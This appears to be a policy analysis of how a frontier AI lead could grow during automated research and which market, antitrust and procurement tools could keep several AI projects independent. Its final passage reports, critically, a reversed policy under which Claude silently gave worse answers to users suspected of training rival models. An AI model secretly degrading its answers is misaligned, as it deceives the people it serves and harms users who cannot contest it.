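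### What unreleased models hide

Three internal Anthropic models scored 175.8 in August, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November on the company's own version of the index. The November model scored 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2, a bigger step than the one from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1.

Comparing public models puts Anthropic 3 points ahead of OpenAI, and comparing Anthropic's best internal model with OpenAI's best public one puts it 10 points ahead. Neither figure is the true gap, because OpenAI also had a stronger unreleased model in November and Anthropic has no index score for it. OpenAI could be further behind than the public models suggest, or it could be ahead.

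Both companies have also published pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unfamiliar text after the first stage of its training, so lower is better. It doesn't show which company is ahead, because each used different text. It also doesn't measure what a model learns in the second stage, reinforcement learning, when the developer rewards it for solving problems. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than its o3 model but scored lower on Anthropic's index, 137 against 149 (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026).

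Outside evaluators can see more, but they can't always share it. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR reported its main conclusions but said Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because it could "accelerate other AI developers". That is a sensible reason for a company in a race, but the redactions also prevent rivals and the public from checking how large the lead is.

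Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies regularly publish three measurements: how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. The first and third would help outsiders judge whether one project was about to pull away, if every project reported them in the same way.

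Small leads already affect decisions. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. If the public models are a fair guide, six weeks is most of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI.

### How a lead of a few months could grow

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. Cotra argued in June 2026 that they might not stay this close once AI research is automated. If AI greatly speeds up research, the same lead in months would represent much more progress. Cotra thinks there is a good chance that a company a few months ahead around the time AI matches people at AI research would quickly build systems vastly more powerful than any competitor's. If that company were Anthropic, people might have to rely on Claude itself for protection against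 Claude.

Cotra gives no figures, but suppose one company is three months ahead of another and both are progressing at today's pace. The leader's AI then becomes good enough to make its research ten times faster. When the rival reaches the same point three months later, the leader will have made thirty months of progress at today's pace. On Epoch's index, at 1.2 points a month, that would be 36 points, the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-6 Astra.

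The gap in capability generally equals the lead in months multiplied by the leader's research speed over those months. At twice today's pace, a three-month lead amounts to six months of progress at today's pace, and at four times the pace it amounts to a year. Research will probably pass through speeds like these before it reaches ten times today's pace, so the gap should widen gradually, and outsiders with good access might see it happening.

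Once the rival's research also runs ten times faster, the gap stops growing, unless the leader has become faster still. If the leader slows down first, the rival catches up. Suppose the tenfold speed lasts a year for each company and then progress falls back to today's pace. The leader would be thirty months of progress ahead from the third month to the twelfth, and the rival would then close nearly all of that gap in the three months before it also slowed down. The leader would therefore have an overwhelming advantage for about nine months, which may or may not be long enough to take over a government. The rival would catch up too late if someone had already used the lead to seize power.

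### Whether each improvement speeds up the next

The leader's speed will keep rising only if improvements in AI software make further improvements come faster. Economists and forecasters sum this up in a number called r. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a common way to estimate it:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

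Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a project gets from a given amount of computing, and r is the number of times it doubles when research inputs double. Once AI does all the research, more efficient software also lets the same chips do more research. Progress then accelerates if r is above 1, because the extra research more than makes up for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and slows if r is below 1.

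The table shows a simplified case. The leader's first doubling of efficiency after automation takes four months, its stock of chips stays the same, and doubling research effort doubles the pace of progress. The rival follows the same path three months behind.

| r | Length of the leader's fourth doubling | Leader's efficiency compared with the rival's after its first doubling | After its fourth doubling |
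|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 months | 1.6 times | 1.05 times |
| 1 | 4 months | 1.7 times | 1.7 times |
| 1.2 | 2.8 months | 1.7 times | 2.1 times |
| 2 | 1.4 months | 1.7 times | 3.5 times |

The value of r makes little difference at first, but by the fourth doubling it determines whether the rival has almost caught up or is rapidly falling behind.

Published estimates of r leave both outcomes open. In a 2025 report for Forethought, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of about 1.2. They estimated about a 60% chance that automated research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time. The example above, with ten times today's pace for a whole year, roughly matches the 20% case. At three times today's pace, a three-month lead would amount to nine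 months of progress at today's pace, which is serious but perhaps not decisive.

Other forecasts give the length of takeoff directly. In the AI Futures Project's example of three racing companies, which Gan used, takeoff lasts 18 months. A three-month lead is a sixth of that time. If takeoff lasted ten years, the same lead would be a fortieth, and a rival would have far more time to respond.

Estimates of r may also be too high, because many improvements in algorithms help large training runs more than small ones. In recent years companies have used new methods to train much bigger models, so some of the apparent gain came from the extra computing power. During a fast takeoff there would be little time to add chips, so the same discoveries would help less.

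Davidson thinks this bias is small, and uses invented numbers to show why. Suppose a company's 2026 model uses 3 × 10^25 operations, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match it. The new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. To remove the effect of the larger run, the company could train a model with the 2026 methods on the 2025 budget of 10^25 operations. If the old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match that smaller model, the new methods are 2.5 times as efficient at constant computing. Using this lower figure reduces r but might easily leave it above 1. Davidson calls on AI companies to publish the real numbers, since outsiders can't do this calculation without them.

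### Whether computing power holds the leader back

Even a million AI researchers would have to test their ideas, and experiments need chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to:

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

Research labour includes both people and AI. With ten times the labour and no extra chips, research would go 3.5 times faster, so a three-month lead would grow to about ten and a half months of progress instead of thirty. Reaching ten times the pace with the same chips would take about 66 times the labour. An AI company might well do that by running many more copies of its models, although the copies need chips too. The formula may also overstate the speedup, because it assumes that more labour can make up for a shortage of computing without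 limit. If some experiments have to run at full size for weeks, extra researchers won't make them finish sooner.

The leader could therefore gain a lot by turning its lead into more chips. Under the formula, doubling its research computing would raise its speed by 37%. New factories and data centres take years to build, so in the short run it would have to outbid rivals for existing capacity, which would also leave them with less. The quickest way to get more might be to cut off its own customers. A company that uses half its computing to serve them could double its research computing overnight, but it would lose most of its income. Investors might accept that for a few months if they believed the company was about to pull far ahead of its rivals.

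A company with slightly worse AI but twice the computing power for research could also keep pace with the leader or even overtake it. Google has its own chips and one of the largest stocks of computing power in the world, so it could be a stronger rival in a takeoff than its AI's ranking in any given month suggests.

Some evidence suggests that research has already sped up. According to Tadepalli, METR attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that the true share is below half, because a company has good reason to buy more computing for experiments when its researchers become more productive, and the added computing accounts for part of the acceleration. If so, rivals that can buy chips can match more of the acceleration than METR's figure implies.

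*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen seven times faster since about February 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. But measures of overall capability have not accelerated nearly as much, and public models have not replaced skilled staff everywhere. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The unreleased models are stronger, however, and a takeoff would start with them.

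### How rivals catch up, and what a secretive leader could stop

Downloadable models have repeatedly fallen behind the frontier and then caught up to within months of it. In *The Great AI Game*, an analysis for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, Späth (2026) compares this pattern to a rubber band. Späth expects that whether the pattern continues will depend on a contest between companies that want to protect their best models and others that want to reproduce them cheaply.

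#### Published ideas and people who move

Latecomers gain a great deal from free public research. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total reduction is a factor of 44 in six years, or a little under 2 per year.

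*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* put the gain across the industry at about sixfold a year. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Patel and Han used very small training runs and looked only at pretraining. Still, one would expect this difference if companies kept many of their best methods private.

Rivals can also work out a method that nobody has published. OpenAI did not explain how it had trained o1 to reason at length before answering, but it showed that this worked. DeepSeek released R1, a similar model with public weights, about four months after OpenAI's first preview. A leader that kept its new models secret would not give competitors this kind of hint.

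Staff take ideas with them when they change employers, and California, where most of the American companies are based, generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. A company can still divide its research so that few employees know the whole method. Automation would help it do this, because if AI systems made the discoveries and only a dozen people understood them, a rival would have few people to hire.

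#### Training on a stronger model's answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This is much cheaper than discovering independently how to get such answers. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

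On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. In talks with the United States in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, according to a Reuters report in November. Distillation is a standard technique, but that doesn't answer the complaint that the companies broke the terms of their access to the models.

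An American official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was one factor among several. This matters for pluralism because, if the official is right, much of the Chinese projects' apparent strength depends on continued access to American models. They might then fall back quickly if that access ended.

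American companies can look for suspicious accounts, limit how much a customer may ask and hide their models' reasoning, but these measures can't fully prevent distillation while a company sells to millions of people. But nobody can distil a model that its developer uses only internally. If the leader stopped releasing its best models, its rivals could immediately learn only from its older, weaker ones. Cotra's suggestion that companies should have to sell any model they use internally would let rivals keep distilling the leader's best models.

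#### Buying computing power

A rival with money can buy or rent chips unless the leader controls the supply. Anthropic rents chips from SpaceX, so it doesn't fully control its own supply. Government restrictions can also limit access to chips, as they do for Chinese developers. Whether rivals can raise the money depends on investors and on which companies are allowed to merge.

| Way of catching up | Could a secretive leader stop it? |
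|---|---|
| Reading published research | Yes for its own new ideas, though rivals can still publish theirs and rediscover some of the leader's |
| Hiring the leader's staff | Partly, and more easily once AI does most of the research |
| Training on the leader's outputs | Yes, by keeping its best model internal; only partly if it sells the model |
| Building on other developers' public weights | No |
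| Buying or renting chips | Only if it owns the supply, outbids everyone or has a government's help |
| Stealing the weights | Partly, with very good security |

A leader that depends on sales loses revenue if it keeps its best models secret, because customers will move to rivals with better public models. But secrecy becomes more attractive as takeoff approaches, when another month of private research could be worth more than a month's revenue. The routes by which rivals have kept up so far are therefore most likely to close when rivals need them most. A leader that started a takeoff with only a small lead could then keep its rivals from copying much of what it learned afterwards.

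### What cheaper training runs mean for latecomers

Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and some used far fewer. Outsiders had generally assumed that they used more. State laws in California and New York use the same figure to decide which models count as frontier models.

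Older figures from Epoch also show that the size of a training run can be a poor guide to a model's ability. Epoch estimates that xAI used about 3.5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 3, nearly 90 times as many as the roughly 4 × 10^24 DeepSeek used for R1. The two models came out within weeks of each other in early 2025, and both scored about 139 for overall ability. The comparison makes DeepSeek look somewhat more efficient than it was, because R1 had extensive training in reasoning and many people regard Grok 3 as unusually inefficient.

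Gains in training efficiency let latecomers that can learn the latest methods compete without first building the world's largest data centre. If efficiency improves sixfold a year and everyone has the same methods, a project with half the leader's computing power for training can match today's best model in less than five months, and one with a tenth of it can do so in about fifteen.

Training methods are becoming six times as efficient each year, which leaves latecomers that can't learn the new methods at a disadvantage. A project six months behind needs about 2.4 times as much computing to train an equally good model, and one two years behind needs 36 times as much. Buying more computing can make up for the first gap, but hardly the second. If a leader's methods began to improve ten times as fast, the same sixfold gain would take about five weeks, and no rival could buy chips fast enough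 to compensate.

Frontier research isn't cheap even when training runs are small. Kaplan calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because companies use it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. A latecomer saves mostly by knowing which experiments worked, so it can skip the ones that failed. If the leader hides its results, every rival has to repeat those failed experiments.

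Kaplan also thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without slowing its research or using more than 10^26 operations in any single training run. A government that watched only for huge training runs could then miss one project starting to pull away. It would also need to know how good the developer's internal models were and how fast its research was going, which only the developer and a few evaluators can now see.

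## What would keep several projects viable and separate?

A project that can match the leader's methods still has to pay for its chips, survive a bad year for investors and stay independent of its competitors. Governments have tools for all three problems, and they developed most of them for railways, telephone companies and arms makers. The tools cost money, several would speed up the race, and a few would put one office in charge of something every project needs.

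### The price of computing

West (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft reported $130.65 billion of capital spending on data centres in the first three months of 2026, 71% more than a year earlier. At that time they expected to spend about $700 billion over the full year, and by October the plans Fortune reported totalled as much as $740 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI have no older businesses to pay for building on this scale, so they rent much of their computing power from companies like these.

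Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, put Anthropic's future computing and infrastructure commitments at $542 billion or more. SpaceX alone could receive up to $120.5 billion through 2029. Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" and might learn enough about its operations to compete with it better.

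A law could require cloud companies to treat rival AI projects equally, as American law came to require of railways. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required railways to carry anyone's goods at reasonable rates, although the rules took nearly two decades to work properly, according to Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*. A cloud company under a similar duty would have to offer Anthropic capacity on the same terms as its own research teams. The companies might build fewer data centres if they had to share them. Somebody would also have to decide who waits when chips are short, and a regulator with that job would have power over every project. An auction would remove the regulator's discretion but favour the richest bidder.

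Anthropic is trying to protect itself by other means. It has written software that moves its work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so it depends less on any one supplier. It has also begun to lease its own data centres, at a cost of $125.2 billion over five years. Partners will provide the land, power and buildings. The leases make Anthropic more independent of its competitors but leave it with larger fixed costs to cover if its business does badly.

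### A publicly funded research commons

Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the data company Databricks, wants a shared alternative to the private companies. His *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* proposes a "research commons" that would give university and independent researchers very large amounts of computing power, access to the best models and professional support. Governments, philanthropists and willing companies would pay for it. Scientists could then work near the frontier without joining a private company, and could publish what they found.

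Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions of dollars and accepts that the commons would not match the largest companies' budgets. He hopes scarcity would push its researchers towards cheaper designs and neglected safety methods. The commons would therefore probably not be a frontier project, and it could not defend anyone against a hostile leader's AI. It could still examine the leader's models, train independent auditors and help smaller companies catch up.

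Published results would also reach criminals and foreign competitors. A commons that worked on dangerous capabilities would have to restrict some of its research, and whoever decided what to restrict would have some of the power over access that Konwinski objects to in private hands. Relying on public money is another weakness, because a government that disliked an audit could cut the auditor's budget. An endowment or funding from several countries would reduce that risk.

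### What would happen if the money ran out

Anthropic has committed to pay its suppliers large sums over many years, while most of its customers pay by use and can leave with little or no notice. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, put the total commitments as high as $750 billion, including chip leases. At least $475 billion of that is for cloud computing, and Anthropic must pay much of it whether or not customers use its AI. In June 2026 it had contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future sales.

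Anthropic's business is good at present. It took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on computing. If revenue had been half as large, the same computing bill would have used up nearly all of it, leaving little for salaries. The share offering in November raised about $81 billion, which gives Anthropic time but covers only about a sixth of its cloud commitments.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a crash could leave the industry more concentrated than before. He thinks dominant firms could absorb their rivals, as happened with the railways, unless regulators act first. A failing company's creditors want the best price they can get, and after a crash the few firms with money to spend are usually the strongest competitors.

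American railways consolidated after a financial panic in 1873, and by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's railway mileage, as Kshirsagar recounts. Telephone and internet companies consolidated in the same way after the crash of the early 2000s, when Level 3 bought the assets of several bankrupt competitors and Verizon absorbed MCI, formerly WorldCom. In both cases the public kept tracks or cables that lasted for decades. Kshirsagar doubts that an AI crash would leave anything as useful, because AI chips last only one to three years before they wear out or become obsolete. In that case, newcomers could not build a competitive project from what remained.

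That may be too pessimistic about old chips. A hundred thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, announced in 2022, could perform 10^26 operations in about a month at 40% of their rated speed. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed fewer operations than that. The owner would pay more for electricity than a competitor with new chips, and would need many more operations for experiments. A newcomer with cheap second-hand chips could still train a strong model if it knew the right methods.

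The companies most likely to survive a crash are those that earn money elsewhere. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can afford losses on AI for years, and they sell computing to whichever project succeeds, as AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues at length. But even they are stretched. The Next Web reported in October that the building boom had pushed Google's parent, Alphabet, and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they were spending more than their businesses brought in.

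#### Rescue, nationalisation or sale

A government could lend a failing project money or guarantee its debts. This would keep its staff and models together, but taxpayers would bear losses that investors had agreed to risk, and other companies might gamble more if they expected the same help. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Sherer urges policymakers to prepare now to resist demands for bailouts.

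Nationalising a failing AI company would keep its project going without rescuing its shareholders. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control if they fail. The public would receive the benefits of their research. But one government would own both, so two of the strongest checks on a president's use of AI would become part of the president's administration. Separate boards with fixed terms and guaranteed budgets would give the laboratories some independence, as they do for central banks, as long as the government respected them.

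Selling a failing project to a buyer that has no frontier project would keep the number of projects the same. American bankruptcy law lets a company keep operating under court protection while it looks for money or a buyer, and a short-term public loan could keep its researchers from leaving in the meantime. The creditors would probably object to such a sale, because a competitor that wanted to remove a rival might pay more.

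### Merger control

In the United States, the Clayton Act of 1914 forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition. Companies must notify the authorities of large mergers in advance, and the authorities can ask a court to block them. A sale by a failing company can be an exception, but the company has to show that it faces a grave probability of failure, that it has little hope of reorganising, and that no other buyer is available. In the crash that Wheeler fears, several companies might be able to show all three.

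The number of frontier projects left after a sale therefore depends on the buyer. If Google bought a failing Anthropic, there would be one fewer, but if Amazon bought it, the number would stay the same because Amazon's own models are not at the frontier. A government that wanted to preserve pluralism could announce in advance that one frontier project may not buy another while any other serious buyer exists, even one offering a lower price.

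SpaceX's merger with xAI in February 2026 did not reduce the number of independent projects, because Elon Musk already controlled both companies. The merger may have made xAI more secure financially by giving it a parent with other sources of income. But from May, the combined company rented computing capacity to Anthropic. A merger authority that counted only the number of frontier projects would have missed how much Anthropic would come to depend on a competitor.

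Companies can also absorb a rival without buying it. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a developer of large AI models, and paid about $650 million, mostly for a licence to its technology. Inflection survived but stopped competing to build the best models. Merger rules would have to cover such deals without preventing researchers from changing jobs.

Breaking up a company is much slower than blocking a merger. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and the court did not decide on remedies until September 2025. Baer and Wheeler argue in *Too little, too late* that after-the-fact enforcement cannot keep pace with technology markets. An AI takeoff could be over long before a case like Google's was decided.

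Some economists think strict merger control would do more harm than good. Jamison (2026), in *In AI, Bigger Firms Mean Faster Progress*, rejects the idea that large companies mean less innovation and thinks aggressive antitrust intervention would be misguided. Investors put money into small companies partly because a large one might buy them, so some would invest less if the law prevented such sales. Officials could also abuse their power over mergers by basing decisions on whether the companies please the president.

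### Investors with stakes in several projects

Large technology companies now own parts of several frontier projects at once, including some they compete with. In July 2026 Google owned about 5% of SpaceX (Mullick, 2026, *Google now owns 5% of SpaceX after historic IPO*), a stake worth $94.1 billion (Dina, 2026, *Google reveals it holds $94.1bn in SpaceX shares*). Amazon paid $50 billion for about 5% of OpenAI, according to a Financial Times report repeated in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. Amazon could also raise its share of Anthropic to 23.8% by converting all its loans to the company into shares (Technopolis News, 2026, *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO*).

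| Investor | Stakes in frontier projects | What else it does |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 13.7% of Anthropic and about 5% of SpaceX | Trains Gemini, designs chips and rents out computing |
| Amazon | 14.7% of Anthropic and about 5% of OpenAI | Designs chips and rents out computing |
| Microsoft | About 27% of OpenAI, and shares in Anthropic | Rents out computing and sells AI products |
| Nvidia | An agreed $10 billion purchase of Anthropic shares | Designs most AI chips |

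These investors mostly cannot tell the companies what to do. Microsoft's holding in OpenAI is slightly larger than the OpenAI Foundation's 26%, but the non-profit foundation appoints the board (Pritchard, 2026, *Who Owns ChatGPT?*). Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic gain votes only when sold to an outsider. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, sees the stakes as hedges that pay off if the investor's own AI fails.

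Investors without voting rights can still influence a company through the services it needs from them. Sales through cloud companies' online marketplaces brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes. If Amazon or Google wanted a concession, it could list Anthropic's models less prominently, delay new chips or offer less money in the next round of investment.

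Tech Policy Press' *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* argues that regulators should make companies unwind their shareholdings in AI developers, and treats a 2025 Federal Trade Commission staff report as a guide to bringing antitrust cases. According to that report, deals that exchange cloud computing for shares tie promising developers to the companies they might otherwise displace.

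The main difficulty is finding other investors with enough money. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other suppliers of chips or computing agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares as part of its November offering. Forced sales could lower the share price just when a project needed to raise more money, and the richest replacements might be foreign governments. A milder rule would let the investors keep their shares but forbid them to appoint directors, see a rival's research plans or link the supply of computing to further investment. This would cost less, but regulators would struggle to detect violations.

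### Common dependence on Nvidia and TSMC

Amazon's and Google's chips reduce the projects' dependence on Nvidia but do much less to reduce their dependence on TSMC, which manufactures chips for all three companies. If war or an earthquake stopped TSMC's factories in Taiwan, every Western project would have to manage with the chips it already had.

A shutdown of this kind would not favour any one company at first, but after a few months it would help the project with the most working chips, because its rivals could no longer catch up by buying more. A supplier could also favour some companies deliberately. Nvidia now has a financial interest in Anthropic, and in a shortage it could send its best chips to the companies it partly owns. A law could require chipmakers to fill orders without favouring companies they partly own and to publish how they divide their output. Suppliers would reply that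 they have good reasons to serve large, reliable customers first, and a regulator would struggle to tell those reasons from favouritism.

A second source of manufacturing would make the supply of chips more secure. Governments already subsidise factories outside Taiwan, including TSMC's in Arizona and those of its competitors Samsung and Intel. Such factories cost tens of billions of dollars and take years to build. A new TSMC plant also spreads the risk of an earthquake or a blockade but does not create an independent supplier. Subsidies can also create dependence on government. The American government took about 10% of Intel in August 2025 in return for earlier grants, so a project that used Intel's factories would rely on a company partly owned by a government that independent projects might be needed to restrain.

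### Safety rules that only large companies can afford

Suppose a safety law required every developer to spend $50 million a year on audits, security and reports. That would be about 0.1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, at the rate of its second-quarter sales, but half the revenue of a newcomer with sales of $100 million. The law would protect established companies from competition even if nobody intended it to.

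A reputation for safety can have a similar effect without any law. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the largest AI companies could hold back smaller competitors by presenting themselves as the safest choice for investors. Fortune's *As AI giants warn of existential risk* (2026) carried the story and the companies' replies. Anthropic said it had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI said it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

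Proposals to keep several projects viable usually exempt smaller developers from some rules. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would require outside testing only for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three dangers worse. Government could block a model that failed, with protections against political favouritism.

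Such a threshold is hard to set because training a model of a given capability takes less and less compute. A limit of 10^26 operations, the figure in California's and New York's laws, would have exempted most of Anthropic's models in 2026. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, matching a model that needs 10^26 operations today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 a year from now. If lawmakers keep lowering the limit to cover dangerous models, they will also cover more and more small companies.

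Duties could instead depend on what a model can do. Every developer would run a cheap screening test, and only models with dangerous abilities would need a full audit and strong security. Exempting a dangerous model because its owner is poor would be a mistake, since it would be just as useful to a thief or terrorist as any other. Public money could pay for small developers' audits, which would make it easier for them to enter the field without weakening the requirements. Amodei would allow either a government agency or several approved private organisations to do the testing. Competition among private testers might lower prices, but some testers might attract customers by being lenient.

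### Making companies sell what they use

Cotra would require AI companies to let anyone buy whatever model they use internally. A company then could not secretly give its executives an AI workforce far better than everyone else's. The army, the courts and competing companies could buy the same model and use it to protect themselves. Cotra offers the rule as an alternative to keeping several companies level, which she considers hard to engineer and likely to leave them less time for safety work. The rule would protect people even if only one company had a frontier model, although it would also help rivals keep up.

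Outside inspectors would have to check that the model on sale was the one in use. Lawmakers would also have to settle several details that could defeat the rule:

- **Price.** A company could technically offer its model for sale at a billion dollars a day. The law would need a limit, such as the price at which the company charges its own research teams.
- **Quantity.** A company that ran ten million copies and sold access to ten thousand would still have an enormous advantage. It might have to offer outsiders a fixed share of its computing.
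- **Versions.** Developers produce new versions of a model all through training, and researchers test many of them. The duty might begin when a version starts to do ordinary work inside the company.

The most serious objection is that some models are too dangerous to sell. Public access to an AI that can design a virus would be far worse than a temporary monopoly on it. The company could restrict sales of such a model to vetted buyers, as Forethought recommends for dangerous capabilities, but if the government chose the buyers, it might leave out its critics.

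A strict version could make companies more cautious. If a model was unsafe to sell, the company could not use it internally, even to build its successor, until the problem was fixed. The same rule would make a government ban on sales far more powerful. Under this rule, the Commerce Department's June 2026 order that made Anthropic withdraw two models would also have stopped Anthropic's own researchers from using them. A president could have used that to cripple a company he disliked.

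### Paying to keep a second supplier

The American government has long paid for competition between two suppliers. In the best-known case, Pratt & Whitney was the only maker of engines for the F-15 and F-16 fighters in the 1970s. The engines wore out quickly and sometimes stalled in flight, and Air Force officials thought the company was slow to fix them. The Air Force therefore paid General Electric to develop an alternative.

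In February 1984 the US Air Force gave General Electric 75% of the next year's order for fighter engines and Pratt & Whitney 25%. The two companies then competed for a share of the order each year, so the loser of one round stayed in business and could win more in the next. Pratt & Whitney improved its engine, and both companies offered better warranties. Air Force figures that the Government Accountability Office cited to Congress in 2007 suggest that competition saved about 30% on buying F-16 engines and 21% on their lifetime cost. These savings are estimates, since nobody knows what a sole supplier would have charged.

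The government had to pay for a second development programme, and for two sets of spare parts and training. Whether a second supplier is worth the extra cost depends on the size of the order. When Congress considered a second engine for the F-35 fighter, the Government Accountability Office calculated that competition would have to save a little over 10% to recover that cost. The Pentagon thought the second engine was a waste of money and ended its development in 2011, after spending about $3 billion on it, and the F-35 has had a single engine supplier ever since.

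The way the Air Force divided its orders is the most useful lesson for AI. If a government gives its whole contract to the best bidder, the losers may abandon the work. A guaranteed minimum share keeps each supplier's staff, security clearances and equipment in place, and the chance of a larger share gives it a reason to improve. An army that buys AI this way also reduces the danger of a coup by any one supplier.

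Governments have much less influence over AI companies than over makers of fighter engines, who can sell to almost no one else. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with four AI companies were worth up to $200 million each, less than 2% of what Anthropic now earns in a quarter. Military orders of that size could sustain a company's defence team, but not a frontier project.

Competition would also give the government more leverage over its suppliers, whatever it wanted from them. The Air Force used its leverage to get more reliable engines. In 2026 Hegseth pointed to other vendors when he demanded that Anthropic drop its limits on surveillance and weapons. A purchasing law that protects pluralism would have to prevent officials from taking away a company's minimum share for refusing an unlawful or dangerous use.

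### Designs between one project and several

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes spreading ownership of AI projects around the world. AI companies would sell shares to people, funds and governments almost everywhere, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. Investors at home and abroad would then have a personal reason to defend the companies' property rights, and a country like China could buy a share of the leading project instead of racing against it.

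Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than a national project. He measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. An American project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96 across the world's population. Ownership of the world's shares is also extremely unequal, but slightly less so, at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92.

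Bostrom describes one version with a single company and another with several, and does not choose between them. In the single-company version, the government might subsidise the company, let it buy its competitors and restrict their access to chips. The version with several companies drops those measures and is close to the present arrangement. The one disadvantage Bostrom sees in having several companies is that each has less influence over how people use AI. If one refuses to build a harmful product, another may build it for the profit.

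Several companies would provide as many centres of control as they had separately run boards. Wide share ownership would not by itself add any, and could reduce the number if the same large funds held most of the votes in every company. The host government could still block any company's products. Bostrom suggests placing data centres in several countries, which would partially check the host government because the other countries could seize the data centres if it broke its promises.

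Another design would have one project train the base models while five or more competing companies adapt and sell them. The law would limit the project to pretraining, which is the first stage of training, along with safety tests and the further training those tasks required. This would end the race between Western projects to train larger base models, and no single seller could charge monopoly prices.

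Under the design, several companies would control products, but only one project would control the underlying models, so every company's products would have the same hidden flaws. The project would also need AI agents to help with its research, so it alone would have the best AI for building better AI, which is the most valuable capability in a takeoff. The legal limits on the project would have to hold even if its staff used that AI to get around them.

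A single training project with many sellers might not even end the race. If the sellers did the reinforcement learning, which now adds much of a model's ability, they could race one another at that stage. If the project did it as well, the sellers would have little left to do except turn the model into a product. Two or three training projects, each with many sellers, would be safer against domination but would bring back some of the competition between projects.

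| Design | Who can train a new frontier model | Who could stop or corrupt all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Several companies with worldwide shareholders | Each company | The host government, or shareholders with votes in all of them |
| One company with worldwide shareholders | That company | Its board, or the host government |
| One training project and many sellers | The training project | Whoever runs the training project |
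| Three training projects and many sellers | Each training project | The host government, or a common supplier |
| National laboratories made from failed companies | The laboratories and any surviving companies | The government, as far as the laboratories are concerned |

### Preventing exclusion without rescuing weak projects

A project may fail because customers prefer other models, or because a stronger company excludes it by denying it chips, customers or information. Measures against exclusion mostly require equal treatment. A subsidy can keep a project alive in either case, so a government that offers one may end up supporting a company whose models few customers want.

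In 2026, Anthropic gave critics an example of possible exclusion when it adopted a policy that let Claude silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing AI. It reversed the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski objects that Anthropic assumed it had the right to make this decision. A company has a fair interest in stopping rivals from copying its work at little cost. But secretly giving worse answers could also harm a university or small company that had done nothing wrong, and users could not challenge a restriction they did not know about.

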